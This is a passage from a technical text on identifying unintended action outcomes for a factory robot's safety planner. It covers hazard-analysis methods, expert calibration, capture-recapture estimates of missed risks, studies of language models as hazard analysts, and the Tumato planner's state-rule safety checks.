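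In the third step, the team examines each command in four ways, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out in a diagram. It asks whether there would be a hazard if the controller

- did not give the command,
- gave the command,
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stopped it too soon (or, for a command that lasts, continued it too long).

For the factory robot, one hazard is a belt that runs while the robot is in the corridor, which would happen if the planner did not give stop_conveyor before the robot left the workstation. If the planner gave receive_workpiece when the robot already held a piece, the two pieces would collide. The fourth step then leads to the load sensor, because the planner would give that command only if it had wrong information about the load.

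Many of these findings concern when the robot should act rather than what an action can do, so they do not belong on a list of alternative effects. Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so "the belt runs in the corridor" becomes "the belt must be off in the corridor". Vermaelen and Holvoet's model contains almost exactly this constraint as a state rule, which must hold after every possible outcome of every action the policy takes. Other findings become preconditions or sensor requirements. The fourth step does produce some alternative effects, such as a belt that keeps running after the robot sends it a stop command.

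Leveson and Thomas argue that methods of this type can include everything the older techniques find, because they do not restrict the kind of cause. This argument is about what the methods can express, and a particular team may still overlook a broken sensor. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same system for avoiding collisions between cars and found similar results. That is only one system, but it gives a team that already knows FMEA little reason to abandon it. For a planning model, HAZOP is the most direct choice because its answers are already outcomes of actions. A short round of STPA is worth adding for the state rules.

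### Missing branches

Experts often fail to notice that a list is incomplete. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus an "other" branch for all remaining problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version with three of the six main branches missing, and should have counted the failures from those branches under "other".

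| Group | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starter, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starter, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but they assigned only about half as many failures to "other" as they should have. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. From the numbers, the mechanics seem to have done a little better than the students, though only 29 took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but did not fully correct for what was missing.

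In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may assume the diagram contains everything important. All three could affect experts' answers when an engineer gives them a list from the log and asks whether anything is missing.

The experiment shows that a specialist's opinion that a list looks complete is weak evidence that it is complete. This is the reason to ask experts to write their own lists before they see the engineer's. The experiment does not show how many missing causes the participants could have named, because they divided up percentages and did not have to name any causes.

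### Two teams, two lists

Two expert teams can examine the same process and list mostly different failures, so one team's list can be far from complete. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams at two English hospitals run by the same organisation that used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams agreed on the main steps of the process, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists.

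The second team therefore added 33 failures to the first team's 50, but the combined list was still incomplete. Shebl and colleagues invited 56 other health professionals to comment on it. Only three replied, but one pointed out important failures missing from the list, such as not checking for allergies. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which staff reported more often than any other problem with these drugs.

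Potts and colleagues compared a version of FMEA adapted to healthcare with SWIFT, a faster method in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step. A different group of five people used each method. The two groups had the same mix of professions and worked from the same diagram, with the same facilitators, on the same day.

| | SWIFT | FMEA for healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours | 6 hours |
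| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The mismatch was just as large for serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it selected for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

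The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. If the lists are independent samples of all the risks, the total is about

(risks on list 1 × risks on list 2) / risks on both lists.

Ecologists use this *capture-recapture* method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If each partial match counts as half, the workshops' lists of 72 and 61 risks share about 23, so the estimated total is about 72 × 61/23 ≈ 191. Potts and colleagues estimate 190 with a slightly corrected formula. The workshops found about 110 different risks between them, which would leave about 80 on neither list. For the two antibiotic teams, the same formula gives a total of about 147, compared with the 83 they found.

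These totals depend heavily on what counts as a match. In the clinic study, the estimate would fall to about 150 if every partial match counted in full and rise to about 260 if none did. The two groups were also not independent, because they came from the same institutions and used the same diagram. They probably shared blind spots, which would make the estimate too low. For example, neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinics take blood samples.

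The overlap was about a third in both studies, whether the teams used the same method or different ones. This suggests that the choice of people matters at least as much as the method, although the studies examined different processes and the SWIFT team had much less time. An engineer who can get ten experts for a day should probably split them into two separate groups of five. If the groups' lists share only a third of their entries, the engineer should expect another group to find more.

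### Naming an outcome and estimating its probability

An expert who correctly names an outcome may still be badly wrong about how often it occurs. In a study by Shebl and colleagues, two teams gave very different scores even to the failures they had both listed.

People are especially poor judges of very small probabilities. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants decided which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in 10,000 answers, but they were wrong 13% of the time. At odds of a million to one, they were still wrong 10% of the time.

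Those participants were not specialists, but specialists show the same overconfidence. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. In many other experiments, participants gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time but missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

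An engineer who simply asks for the blockage rate will therefore probably get a range that is too narrow. Averaging several experts' estimates helps if their errors differ, but it gives the most overconfident expert as much influence as the best one.

### Cooke's classical model

The statistician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, which weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. These *seed questions* should be close to the subject. For the factory robot, the engineer could ask how many jams per 100,000 transfers occurred last year at other plants, if the engineer has the records and the experts have not seen them.

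For each question, an expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. Over many questions, the true answers should therefore fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the observed proportions for N questions are s, the model calculates

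D = 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The model computes it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten questions with a range and a middle value. One true answer lies below A's range, one lies above it, and the other eight lie inside, four on each side of A's middle values. A's calibration score is 0.83. B gives narrower ranges. Three true answers lie below them, three lie above, and four lie inside, so B's score is 0.0018.

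The model multiplies calibration by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get each expert's weight. Even if B's information score is twice A's, A's weight is about 230 times B's. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and give experts below it zero weight. The final estimate is the weighted average of the experts' distributions for the unknown quantity.

*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 applications of the model. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but on the same questions used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still had the better combined score in 26 of the 33. This advantage came from narrower ranges, but performance weights were less well calibrated than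 equal weights on the held-out questions.

This result is less favourable for safety purposes than it looks, because an engineer who needs an upper limit on a blockage rate cares more about whether the range contains the true rate than about how narrow it is. It is therefore sensible to calculate the equally weighted estimate as well and use the higher upper limit.

Very rare outcomes add a further difficulty, because the robot's log is too short to check an expert's claim that an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The classical model avoids this problem by treating the rate as an unknown quantity for which experts give a range. But the seed questions need known answers, so they must be about outcomes common enough for someone to have measured. The engineer must therefore assume that an expert who estimates ordinary jam rates well is also good at estimating the rate of a jam that nobody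 has recorded.

A short test also detects only large errors. With 20 questions, an expert whose ranges miss the truth six times, three on each side, still gets a calibration score of 0.10, although a well-calibrated expert would miss only twice on average. Because the experts give no values above the 95% one, the test cannot check their beliefs about more extreme values.

### When to use the numbers

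The best argument for using expert probabilities is that some decisions require a judgment of probability, even if nobody writes it down. An engineer who skips a ten-second check has implicitly judged that blockages are rare enough to justify skipping it. If the estimate is explicit, other people can challenge it and later records can correct it. A range may be enough to make the decision. In the earlier example with a three-hour blockage, skipping the check saves time if the blockage rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the experts' combined range is 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,000, their upper limit could be too low by a factor of almost three without changing the decision to skip the check.

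If each blockage wasted ten times as much time, the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall within the range, and the decision would depend on the part of the experts' judgement that is hardest to test. Experts can also give probabilities only for outcomes that someone has named. After two workshops that each missed more than half of the risks, the total of the probabilities on the list would be far too low.

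Expert probabilities are reasonable for decisions about time and money when the decision would be the same even if the estimate were several times too high or too low. They are not a good reason to remove a possible injury from the planner's model. The safety check requires only a statement that the injury can happen, and an expert's estimate that a crushed hand has a one-in-a-million probability is hardly more testable than that statement.

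### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can apply guide words to every action in a planning model within minutes, and several studies have compared such analyses with those of experts. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four language models write complete HAZOP worksheets, without help, from the same diagram of pipes and instruments. The worksheets were over 86% similar to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, including invalid ones.

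So a worksheet can look like an expert's but be mostly wrong about the plant. The models also suggested mainly procedures as safeguards, with little variety. The four models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

A more recent and stronger test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for car manufacturers' safety projects. All concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in different traffic situations. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, described what could happen and who would be at risk. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the engineers' version, and its scores correlated strongly with those of human specialists.

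In most tests the models scored above 0.9 for identifying the people at risk. For the chain of events leading to the danger, they scored at most 0.20, often because they left out a critical detail of the situation. Wu and colleagues describe the models' accounts as plausible and consider the models better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk. But an engineer needs the chain of events to write down an alternative effect. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can think of an unmentioned malfunction, because every case stated the malfunction.

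The models were also poor at rating risk. The automotive safety standard assigns each hazard a level that determines how strict the safety requirements are. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives every level equal weight. Of the hazards that the engineers had assigned levels A to C, the models classified 14.9% as needing no special safety requirements. This rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues prompted the models to write out their reasoning first. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, although they were checking existing answers, which makes agreement easier.

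Language models also rated risks too low in cybersecurity. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated risks in 18 scenarios consistently lower than senior and specialist human experts did. An engineer should not use a model's ratings to discard outcomes as too minor.

Researchers who tested language models on STPA reached similar conclusions about using them without supervision. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini do analyses alone and found weaknesses in both. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyze an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, mainly because it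 was unreliable.

For the factory robot, the engineer can give a model the action descriptions and guide words after the experts have written their own lists, so that the model's suggestions do not narrow the experts' thinking. Someone who knows the machine then checks each suggestion and removes the invalid ones. Ten runs of the model do not replace ten experts, because the runs share the same training and will tend to miss the same outcomes. A large overlap between runs is therefore not evidence that the list is complete.

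## Merging the two lists and keeping them current

The engineer now has one list of outcomes from the log and another from the experts, but the planner needs a single list. To merge them, the engineer has to decide which entries describe the same outcome and which belong in the model.

### What each source misses

A log contains only what happened under past conditions, but this includes outcomes that nobody imagined. Experts can add outcomes that have not happened yet. Several researchers have measured how the two lists differ by checking incident records against an expert list for the same process.

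For the two hospital teams that studied antibiotics, Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' own records from the three years before the teams met. The teams had listed the types of failure in 13 of these incidents. They had missed the other nine, of which seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions that gave the wrong route for the drug.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a similar check on lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. A team listed 36 possible failures, but 13 of 38 reported incidents matched none of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointment times, which the team had overlooked because it concentrated on wrong actions rather than late or missing ones. The HAZOP guide words "no" and "late" might have helped. Another of the 13 was a software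 fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. According to Gilmore and Rowbottom, experts had also missed 13 of 33 incidents in *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data*, a study of another form of radiotherapy.

In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024), hospital staff reported incidents on terminals that displayed 23 failures from an earlier expert analysis as buttons. They submitted 304 reports in 15 months, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis.

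| Study | Incidents or reports | On the expert list |
|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 | 91 (68%) |

These percentages overstate the share of different failures that the experts listed, because staff report common failures repeatedly. The 91 matching reports in the last row concerned only 11 of the 23 listed failures. The hospital derived 16 new failures from the other 42 reports. The reports therefore covered 27 different failures, of which the experts had listed 11, or 41%. But 12 of the experts' 23 failures did not appear in any report, so a list based on the reports alone would have omitted them.

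The missed outcomes can be serious. Those in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study were minor, but seven of the 16 new failures at Kornek and colleagues' hospital had a severity score of 8 out of 10. One of these failures was treating a patient with the wrong plan because someone had created a duplicate file.

Hazard analyses in the process industry have similar gaps. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 69 incident descriptions, most of them from seven Finnish plants. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors overall, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors, and 33% of management and information factors. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that retrospective studies commonly find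 that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

Incident records can also make experts look worse at foreseeing hazards than they are. When plant staff foresee a hazard, they usually do something about it, so the incidents that happen come disproportionately from hazards nobody foresaw.

Having both sources is of little use if nobody combines them. *Data-Based Semi-Automatic Hazard Identification for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios* (Park, 2017) cites a review of 46 accident investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, 21 of which involved problems with hazard analysis. In nine of the 21, nobody had done an analysis; in eight, the analysts had not applied lessons from past incidents; and in four, they had missed a credible scenario. *The sprint project PART I* lists BP's Texas City refinery, the site of a 2005 explosion, among those whose analysts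 had disregarded earlier incidents.

### Estimating what is on neither list

The capture-recapture formula that Potts and colleagues applied to two workshops also works for an expert list and a log. Suppose experts name 12 unintended outcomes of driving to a workstation and docking, the log shows 8, and 5 are on both lists. The engineer then knows of 12 + 8 − 5 = 15 outcomes. The experts named 5 of the 8 outcomes in the log. If they were equally good at naming all the others, their 12 outcomes are five-eighths of the total, which is

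12 × 8/5 ≈ 19.

About four outcomes would then be missing from both lists. Unlike the discovery probability, this estimate does not measure how often the missing outcomes occur.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states that the formula assumes every item is equally likely to be caught. This is rarely true of unintended outcomes. A robot hitting the dock with a bang is easy for experts to think of and hard to miss in a log, while a slight misalignment can escape both.

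Suppose there are 36 outcomes, of which 6 are conspicuous and 30 obscure. The experts name 5 conspicuous outcomes and 7 obscure ones, and the log contains 5 conspicuous and 3 obscure. Even if the two sources are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 5 × 5/6 ≈ 4.2 conspicuous outcomes and 7 × 3/30 = 0.7 obscure ones, or about 5 in total. The engineer gets the same counts as before (12, 8 and 5) and the same estimate of 19, which is little more than half the true number.

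The formula still works if only one of the sources is more likely to include some outcomes than others. A log is more likely to include frequent outcomes, but the formula works if experts name frequent and rare outcomes equally well. If they are worse at naming the rare ones, the estimate is too low. It can be too high if, for example, the experts concentrate on severe injuries that a log of this length would almost never contain.

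Small numbers add more uncertainty. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) uses a Bayesian calculation to show that the usual formulas often underestimate the total. If every total from 15 upwards is equally likely beforehand, the average estimated total for the docking example is about 26, with a 95% upper limit of about 45. The chance that the 15 known outcomes are the complete list is below 3%. These figures still assume that all outcomes are equally easy to find.

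As with the two workshops, the estimated total depends on what counts as a match. One fewer match raises it from 19 to 24, and one more lowers it to 16. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates of defects in software documents. An engineer who has kept each expert's list can use those lists as well as the log.

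In Kornek and colleagues' data, 23 failures were on the expert list, 27 were in the reports and 11 were in both, so the formula gives a total of about 56, compared with 39 known. The true number may well be higher, because staff were shown the experts' failures as buttons, which made them more likely to report those failures.

Any two sources can also miss the same outcomes. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,863 risks described by developers of AI models and 967 from academic and industry frameworks with 869 real incidents. The largest share of the incidents involved malicious use and misinformation. Both lists underrepresented these harms, probably because they depend on how people behave, which is hard to predict. Similarly, the factory robot's designers might not predict what visitors do, and its log would not show it if no visitors came during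 logging.

A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is poor evidence that the list is complete.

### Admitting an entry

An outcome belongs in the model if it can happen, however rarely. The engineer should ask whoever proposes an outcome how the action could physically produce it from a state where the action's preconditions hold. For example, a workpiece could slide off a wet belt, but it could not end up in another building because the robot never leaves the factory.

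The evidence for an outcome from the log is a discrepancy the engineer has traced to the action. The evidence for an expert's suggestion is the mechanism the expert describes, ideally with a case from another plant or a trial on a test rig. The engineer should ask for less evidence when the outcome is more severe. A believable mechanism is enough if a piece could fall on someone's foot, but if the worst result is a scratch and nobody has ever seen it happen, the suggestion can wait until a trial or a log entry supports it.

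Severity should mean the worst credible result, even if the recorded case ended well. If a piece fell on an empty floor, for example, the rating should reflect that a person could have been standing there. Kornek and colleagues rated a near miss in treatment delivery as if the error had occurred in all of the patient's sessions. The incidents in Shebl and colleagues' records had caused minor harm or none, but the expert teams gave most of the corresponding failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10.

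Outcomes that leave the state variables with the same values can share an entry only if they also call for the same response. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team made separate entries for patient-positioning errors of less and more than 5 millimetres because the larger ones required a check by an independent expert. Similarly, the engineer should distinguish a piece hanging slightly over the edge of the belt from one hanging far over it only if the robot can correct the first by itself but needs help with the second. The load variable then needs a value for each.

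People often disagree about which entries match. In Potts and colleagues' study, two researchers independently compared the workshop lists and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). One group had a single entry for a patient not knowing about an appointment, while the other had two entries, based on who had sent the invitation.

Software can suggest duplicates, but people should decide whether to remove them. Rao and colleagues first used a program that treated two risks as duplicates if their wording and meaning were similar enough. A manual check showed that this worked only partly, so one researcher went through every category again and another verified each deletion. They kept the more informative version of each risk and preserved details that applied only to particular models.

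### Disputed entries and long lists

Suppose an operator says that the belt can start by itself after a power cut, and a designer says that a relay prevents this. The engineer can cut the power on a test rig to check. If the belt starts, the operator is right, but the designer may still be wrong even if it stays still in ten trials, because the relay could fail once in a thousand cuts.

If testing does not settle the dispute, the engineer can run the planner with and without the entry. If the policy is the same, the entry can stay. If it differs, the engineer should keep an entry that describes a possible injury but can remove one that could only waste time, noting who disagreed and why.

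Some concerns do not fit the list's format. In one of Potts and colleagues' workshops, participants raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group set it aside because it did not fit the structured process, and it never reached the final list. Potts and colleagues recommend recording such issues and reviewing them regularly. For the robot, these issues might lead to a new sensor or a warning sign instead of an alternative effect.

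Admitting every suggested outcome makes it harder for the planner to find a policy, and some outcomes may require a new variable. If the variable has two values, the robot's model grows from 144 states to 288, and someone has to install a sensor that can tell the values apart.

Reviewing suggestions also takes time. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that only about 10 to 30% of the scenarios from one automated HAZOP program were correct and useful, so reviewers would have had to discard the rest.

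Changing the machine sometimes takes less work than planning around an outcome. If pieces can fall through a gap between the robot and the workstation, covering the gap with a plate may remove both the danger and the need to list it.

### Keeping the list current

Each entry should include its source, its date, the hardware and software in use at the time, and the mechanism. The engineer needs the mechanism later to work out which changes affect the entry. The following invented records are for receive_workpiece.

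| Outcome | Source and date | Mechanism | Change that could justify removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor blocked, load free | Designers, 10 January | A heavy piece stalls the motor | A motor that can move every piece the factory handles |
| Load misplaced | Workshop, 12 May; log, 3 September | The piece stops halfway | None known |
| Floor obstructed | Workshop, 12 May | The piece falls through the gap at the dock | A plate that covers the gap |

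After any change to the hardware, software or site, the engineer should reread the mechanisms and apply the guide words again to every action the change affects. A new belt, for example, affects receiving and delivering pieces as well as stopping the conveyor. A software update may change when the robot reads its sensors. At a new site, the floor, the neighbouring machines and the people are different, so the engineer should interview the local staff. The engineer should keep the old entries until someone has checked that their mechanisms cannot occur at the new site.

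*HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (Kenny, 2019) describes how ExxonMobil does such reviews at its Fawley refinery and petrochemical site in England. Repeated full HAZOPs of the same unit found fewer and fewer significant risks, so the company began alternating them with a shorter study that covers only what has changed since the last study. The team looks at equipment, procedures, raw materials and staffing, as well as incidents at similar plants. A unit qualifies for the shorter study only after it has had at least two full HAZOPs and the company has dealt with nearly all of their findings.

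The shorter study also looks for *creeping change*, small changes that build up gradually without anyone recording them as a change. At one unit, a team had previously rated the risk of overfilling a tower as low. The new review found that the most frequently triggered high-level alarm had gone off 14 times since then. Steam supply interruptions had made unplanned shutdowns more common, and the level could rise too high during the restarts. The interval between alarm tests had also grown from a few months to three or four years. The team raised the estimated frequency of overfilling tenfold and the risk to medium, for this tower and seven similar ones.

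Overfilling a similar tower had caused the Texas City explosion. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes complacency about serious risks there and managers who ignored signs that changes were increasing those risks.

A robot can also change gradually as its belt wears or its workload grows, so the engineer should also review the list at fixed intervals and plot measurements such as retries and motor current over time. Pasman and Rogers mention a tendency to repeat HAZOPs every five years, but a robot that gets new software every month needs more frequent reviews.

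### When an unforeseen outcome occurs

If an action has an outcome that is not in the model, the planner's safety check no longer covers that action. The engineer should suspend the action, save the raw sensor readings, and find out whether the action, a sensor or an outside force was responsible. If the action was responsible, the robot should not use it again until the engineer has added the outcome to the model and the planner has produced a new policy.

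Finding one unforeseen outcome can help uncover others. At Kornek and colleagues' hospital, a safety officer checked whether each report matched an existing entry and, if not, worked backwards to the failures that might have contributed to the event. A group from several professions reviewed these failures before they went onto the list and appeared as new buttons on the terminals. After an unexpected jam during a transfer, the engineer should ask whether delivering a piece can cause the same jam and search old logs for similar readings. It also helps to ask why the experts and the earlier log search missed the jam. If the log did not include the relevant sensor, other outcomes may be missing for the same reason.

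Staff can report a missing outcome only if they know what is on the list. Pasman and Rogers note that plant operators usually know little about the results of a HAZOP and sometimes have no access to them. A short version of the list at each workstation would help.

### Removing an entry

The engineer may remove an entry if its mechanism can no longer occur, or if new evidence shows that it was a mistake, such as a supposed jam that was actually a sensor error. A second person should check the decision, and the engineer should archive the entry with the reason for its removal. If someone later takes the plate off the gap at the dock, the entry for the fallen piece has to go back on the list.

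A long period without an occurrence is weak grounds for removal, because a rare outcome will usually be absent from the log anyway. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an even chance that an outcome is impossible and an even chance that it has a rate of 1 in 100,000. If it is possible, 20,000 transfers will still pass without it 82% of the time. After 200 days without an occurrence, the probability that it is impossible has therefore risen only from 50% to

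0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 55%.

After 100,000 transfers (2.7 years) it is 73%. It reaches 95% after about 300,000 transfers, or more than eight years, assuming nothing about the robot or its work changes in that time.

The entry may also be the reason that the outcome hasn't occurred. Suppose the robot receives pieces only when nobody is near the workstation, because the list includes a caught sleeve. The log then has no transfers in which the belt could have caught a sleeve, so the exposure is zero however long the robot runs. If the engineer deletes the entry, the planner may drop the precaution.

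Failures missing from the logs may also have happened without being reported. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's study, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 incident reports and doctors submitted none, although doctors also make mistakes. Kornek and colleagues allowed for underreporting by letting new reports raise the experts' frequency ratings but never lower them. After 15 months they had raised one of the 23 ratings, and the 12 failures that nobody had reported were still on the list.

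## Planning with outcomes that have no probabilities

Once the alternative effects are in the model, the planner has to account for them without probabilities. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner, Tumato, counts only nominal effects as progress towards the goal but requires every effect to be safe.

### State rules

The engineer defines safety through *state rules*. The factory robot has one: in the corridor and at the charger, its conveyor must be off. Vermaelen and Holvoet define the check for an action a in a state s as

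allowed(a, s) ⇔ every effect in effect(a, s) obeys all state rules,

where effect(a, s) contains the nominal effect and all the alternative effects.

Suppose someone has pushed the robot into the corridor while its belt was running. Four actions have preconditions that hold in this state.

| Action | Possible results | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| stop_conveyor | corridor, belt off | yes |
| move_to_workstation_2 | workstation 2, belt on | yes |
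| move_to_workstation_1 | workstation 1, belt on; or corridor, belt on | no |
| move_to_charger | charger, belt on | no |

Driving to workstation 1 fails the check only because of its alternative effect, which leaves the robot in the corridor with a running belt. Two actions pass, and Tumato chooses stopping the belt, which has a duration of 1, over another driving action, which has a duration of 10. It uses durations only to choose the quickest way out of a forbidden state. Vermaelen and Holvoet write that driving to the charger would also restore safety, but under their published rule it would not, because the belt would still be running when the robot was at the charger.

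Tumato can run several actions at once if they use different resources. Driving uses the motors and stopping the belt uses the conveyor, so a loaded robot at workstation 1 could start both together. But if the robot reached the corridor before the belt stopped, it would break the state rule. So Tumato stops the belt before the robot leaves.

The original version of Tumato had only *reaction rules*, which require or forbid a particular action in a particular situation. The engineer had to find every action that could lead to a running belt in the corridor, write a rule for each one, and revise the rules whenever an action changed. A state rule automatically applies to each new alternative effect, a considerable advantage when the list of outcomes keeps growing.

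### A plan for every state

Tumato translates the model into *constraint satisfaction problems*. Each problem consists of variables and conditions on them, and a program called a constraint solver looks for values that meet all the conditions. Tumato sets up one problem for every valid state. The variables describe what the robot does and which state it is in at each step, up to a maximum plan length of five steps in the factory model. The solver's solution must meet these conditions:

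- The preconditions of every action hold when it starts.
- No two simultaneous actions use the same resource.
- The nominal effects lead from each step to the next and finally to the goal.
- Every possible result of every step obeys the state rules.

The robot's goal depends on the state. If its battery is low, it has to charge the battery. Otherwise, it has to unload if it is carrying a piece and fetch a piece if it is not. For a loaded robot at workstation 1 with its belt running and its battery ok, the solver can find the plan "stop the belt, go to the corridor, go to workstation 2, deliver". Tumato enters only the first action, stop_conveyor, in the policy and repeats the procedure for the other 31 states. It adds constraints as it goes so that plans for different states do not conflict.

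If Tumato finds no solution for a state, it returns no policy and reports the state, so the engineer learns about the problem before the robot starts work. The goal may simply be more than five steps away, in which case the engineer can raise the limit.

On a 1.6 GHz dual-core processor, Tumato took two to three seconds to plan for the factory robot's 32 states and 8 actions. A larger model with 2,688 states and 18 actions took about 75 seconds. These times are short enough for a robot that needs a new policy only when its model changes. But each new variable with two values doubles the number of states. At the larger model's rate of about 0.03 seconds per state, a factory robot with ten more such variables would need about 15 minutes of planning, and one with 20 more would need 11 days.

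*An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) compares Tumato with robot programs that participants with varied experience in computer science wrote however they liked. It examines how usable and effective each approach was, how safely and robustly it dealt with uncertainty, and how easily people could adapt, extend and scale it. The ad hoc programs allowed some flexibility during development but lacked rigorous safety guarantees. Vermaelen and Holvoet conclude that the study supports formal methods as an effective way to develop safe autonomous systems.

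The result about guarantees is unsurprising, since Tumato provides them by construction and a hand-written program has none until someone verifies it. But Tumato's policy is no better protected than a hand-written program against a jam that nobody has listed.

### A grid with unsafe edges

Vermaelen and Holvoet illustrate the safety check with a robot on a 5 × 5 grid. The outer cells are unsafe, perhaps because they lie next to stairs, which leaves a 3 × 3 square of safe cells in the middle. The robot can move up, down, left or right. A move should take it one cell in the chosen direction, but it may also drift one cell to either side. A move to the right therefore has three possible results, all in the next column.

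The table shows which moves pass the check in the inner square.

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | none | down | none |
| **Middle row** | right | any | left |
| **Bottom row** | none | up | none |

From the top left corner of the inner square, moving up or left takes the robot straight into an unsafe cell. If it moves right, it could drift up into the outer row, and if it moves down, it could drift left into the outer column. So it has no safe move, even though the corner cell itself is safe. The same is true of the other three corners.

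Tumato needs an action for every valid state, so it finds no policy for this grid. Vermaelen and Holvoet point out that the engineer can get a policy by adding assumptions that exclude from the valid states any cell without a safe action. But these assumptions do not keep the robot out of those cells. Suppose the robot starts in the left column of the middle row and has to reach the right column. Its first move right is safe and should take it to the centre. A second move right should take it to its destination but could also make it drift into a right-hand corner, where it would be stuck.

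If the engineer makes the corners forbidden as well, every move from the centre fails the check. The robot could reach its destination only by drifting there, which Tumato does not count as a way to reach a goal. A better solution is to change the robot, for example by adding a slower move that does not drift. Each corner would then have two safe moves, and the robot could reach its destination without entering an unsafe cell.

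### Why the robot should reach its goal

Tumato's safety check covers every listed effect. Vermaelen and Holvoet also argue by contradiction that a robot following the policy must reach its goal, but this argument depends on the fairness assumption, that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

Suppose the robot runs forever without reaching the goal. The model has a finite number of states, so the robot visits at least one of them infinitely often. Of the states it visits infinitely often, take the one closest to the goal, measured for example by the number of steps left in the plan. The policy assigns this state an action whose nominal effect moves the robot closer to the goal. The robot takes this action infinitely often, so by the fairness assumption the nominal effect also occurs infinitely often. The robot then visits a closer state infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of the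 closest one.

This argument needs no probabilities, but it gives no upper bound on how long the robot will take. The fairness assumption is reasonable when failures are largely independent. Vermaelen and Holvoet's later paper describes a robot that picks up an object, drops it and tries again. If each attempt has at least an even chance of success whatever happened before, the probability of ten failures in a row is below 0.001.

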